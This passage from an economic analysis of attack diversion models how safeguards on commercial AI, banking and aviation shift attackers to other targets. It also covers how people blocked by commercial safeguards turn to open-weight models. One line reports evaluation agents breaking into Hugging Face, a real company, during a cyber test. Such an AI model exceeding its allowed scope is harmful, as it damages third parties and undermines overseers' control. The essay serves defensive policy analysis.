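Bono extends the model to a defender with N points to protect, such as email, cloud storage and staff laptops. In the most cautious version, the defender's capacity to examine warning signs is fixed, so each point gets 1/N of it. The defender can partly make up for this by using signs from one point to detect attacks at another. If γ is the share of that information that carries over, the marginal effect of the attacker's investment, divided by that of the defender's, is

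R = R₁ × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

before either side has invested. R₁ is the ratio with a single point of attack, and a value of R above 1 favours the attacker.

With an R₁ of 0.5 and ten points, R is 5 if no information carries over, 0.9 if half does, and 0.5 if all of it does. Bono therefore argues that connecting the information matters more than buying additional tools. The model leaves out the cost of raising γ, so it can't show which investment gives the better return.

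Bono also says that complete sharing neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more points to attack, which is true of R but not of the total risk. If each of ten points has a 5 percent chance of a breach and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Closing unnecessary points of access would therefore still reduce the total risk.

When the possible targets belong to different organisations, one defender's spending can shift attacks to another. Suppose an attacker has time to attack only one of two companies, and expects to gain 20 from company A or 15 from company B. Each company's expected loss if attacked equals the attacker's expected gain. If A spends 8 to cut its expected loss to 10, the attacker chooses B instead. A avoids an expected loss of 20, so the spending is worthwhile for A. But the companies' combined expected loss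 falls by only 5, which is less than the 8 that A spent.

Bono expects organisations to spend too much on this kind of private protection and too little on sharing information, which helps everyone who takes part. This argument comes from standard economics, not from the model. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) offers some practical support, describing a trial in which shared intelligence improved a major online platform's detection of fraudulent adverts by 30 percent.

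### Diversion to irreversible harm

An attacker can also switch to a more harmful kind of attack on the same target. Nagaraj and Lee separate actions a firm can detect and undo from those it can't undo. In their model, better detection pushes attackers towards irreversible actions if the attackers' total effort is fixed.

For example, an attacker might earn 3 for each unit of effort on reversible fraud and 2 on irreversible damage, so it puts all its effort into fraud. If detection cuts the return on fraud to 1, the attacker moves all its effort to irreversible damage, and the public may be worse off. But if the attacker could earn 2.5 from honest work, the same detection would make it stop attacking. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the total effort spent on attacks is fixed.

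Nagaraj and Lee also assume that no review can intercept an irreversible action in time, so their conclusion that only prevention works against irreversible actions follows partly from their definition. Some real systems can delay such an action until a person approves it. For instance, a bank that holds a large transfer for a day can cancel it during that time, even if it couldn't reverse the transfer afterward.

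### Open-weight models as a second route

People blocked by a commercial AI model's safeguards can still get dangerous help from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can't monitor or withdraw private copies of these models, so safeguards that depend on watching users don't work on them.

How much this matters depends on how capable the open-weight model is. A harmful project might take 100 hours without AI and 20 hours with the best commercial model. If safeguards add 60 hours for anyone misusing that model, the total becomes 80. But if an open-weight model allows the same project in 50 hours, the attacker will use it instead. The safeguards then add only 30 hours, and strengthening them would add nothing more.

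If the project takes 95 hours with the best open-weight model, the commercial safeguards add the full 60 hours, and stronger ones could add another 15. The same safeguard can therefore be worth twice as much in one year as in another.

Estimates differ on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months. Both estimates concern general capability, and the lag on a particular dangerous task could be longer or shorter. They are also about a year old, which is longer than the lags themselves.

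Whether a safeguard is worth its cost can depend on whether an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months or eight. Suppose misuse of a new capability would cause $10 million of harm a month, and a safeguard prevents 80 percent of it until the open-weight model appears. The safeguard would prevent $24 million of harm over three months and $64 million over eight, so if it cost $40 million, it would be worthwhile only if the open-weight model took more than five months to appear. This assumes that every attacker switches to the open-weight model as soon as it appears, which is unlikely, since large models need expensive chips and some skill to run.

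Varian's point about owners also applies here. Developers of commercial models have reasons to protect them, such as their reputation and the threat of regulation. A developer that gives its model away may suffer less when the model is misused, and so do less to protect it. Beyond a certain point, adding protection to a company's own model may benefit the company more than the public. A funder might then prevent more harm by paying for safety research that open-weight developers can use, such as research on how to leave dangerous material out of training data.

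Another option is to protect the steps an attacker must take whichever model they use. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skills. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request, and a better open-weight model doesn't remove that check. In software, fixing a flaw protects against attackers with any model, although fixes are often slow.

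Safeguards on public products also don't cover a developer's internal tests. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

### Why diversion is often partial

Despite these examples, research on crime gives reasons to think that partial protection can be worthwhile. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) re-examined airport metal detectors using a different database, looking only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. They found that some other kinds of attack became more common and some less. They also cite a long line of research in which diversion is far from inevitable and protecting one place sometimes reduces crime in unprotected places.

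Terrorists who value a target highly enough may also stay with it despite a massive increase in security, as Enders and Sandler (2005) note in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*. They examined attacks from 1968 to 2003 to see whether tighter security in rich countries after September 11, 2001 had pushed terrorism into poor ones. They found no clear general shift to poor countries, though attacks with American casualties were an exception. They found stronger evidence of a move towards the Middle East and Asia, where terrorists could attack American targets closer to home.

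British banking figures give a rough upper limit on how much blocked fraud criminals replace with other fraud. UK Finance reports that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025 and that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud of all kinds. If criminals had replaced everything the banks stopped, they would have stolen at least £1.68 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the £1.68 billion may count several attempts to steal the same money. Some diversion probably did occur. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams, in which the victim makes the payment, reached record highs, while losses from impersonation and invoice scams fell to record lows.

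The benefit that remains after diversion depends on how many attacks move and how harmful they are in their new form. If a safeguard prevents one unit of harm, a share f of the attacks moves elsewhere, and each of those does k times as much harm as before, the net benefit is

1 − f × k.

If half the attacks move, the safeguard keeps 80 percent of its value when the substitutes do 40 percent as much harm as the original attacks, but it increases total harm when they do three times as much. The metal-detector studies provide some evidence about f, the share of attacks that move, but attack counts provide little evidence about k, the relative harm of the substitutes.

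With AI misuse, k may often be below 1, because an attacker who would have preferred the best commercial model has to settle for a weaker one. The weaker model may make more mistakes or leave the attacker to do the hardest steps alone. Bono describes a similar effect. When a defender gets better at spotting complex attacks, determined attackers may switch to simpler and less powerful ones instead of giving up.

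Safeguards that delay attackers can be useful even if every attacker eventually finds another route. If the owners of computer systems repair 10 percent of their remaining flaws each month, a six-month delay lets them remove 47 percent before attackers get the same capability. The delay is much less useful if nobody makes repairs in the meantime.

Measuring diversion is harder for AI than for aviation. Newspapers reported both hijackings and kidnappings, so Enders and Sandler could count them. A company can count the requests that its safeguards block, but it can't see what those users then do with an open-weight model on their own computers. A funder therefore can't use a fall in misuse of the company's own products to measure how much harm the safeguards prevented.
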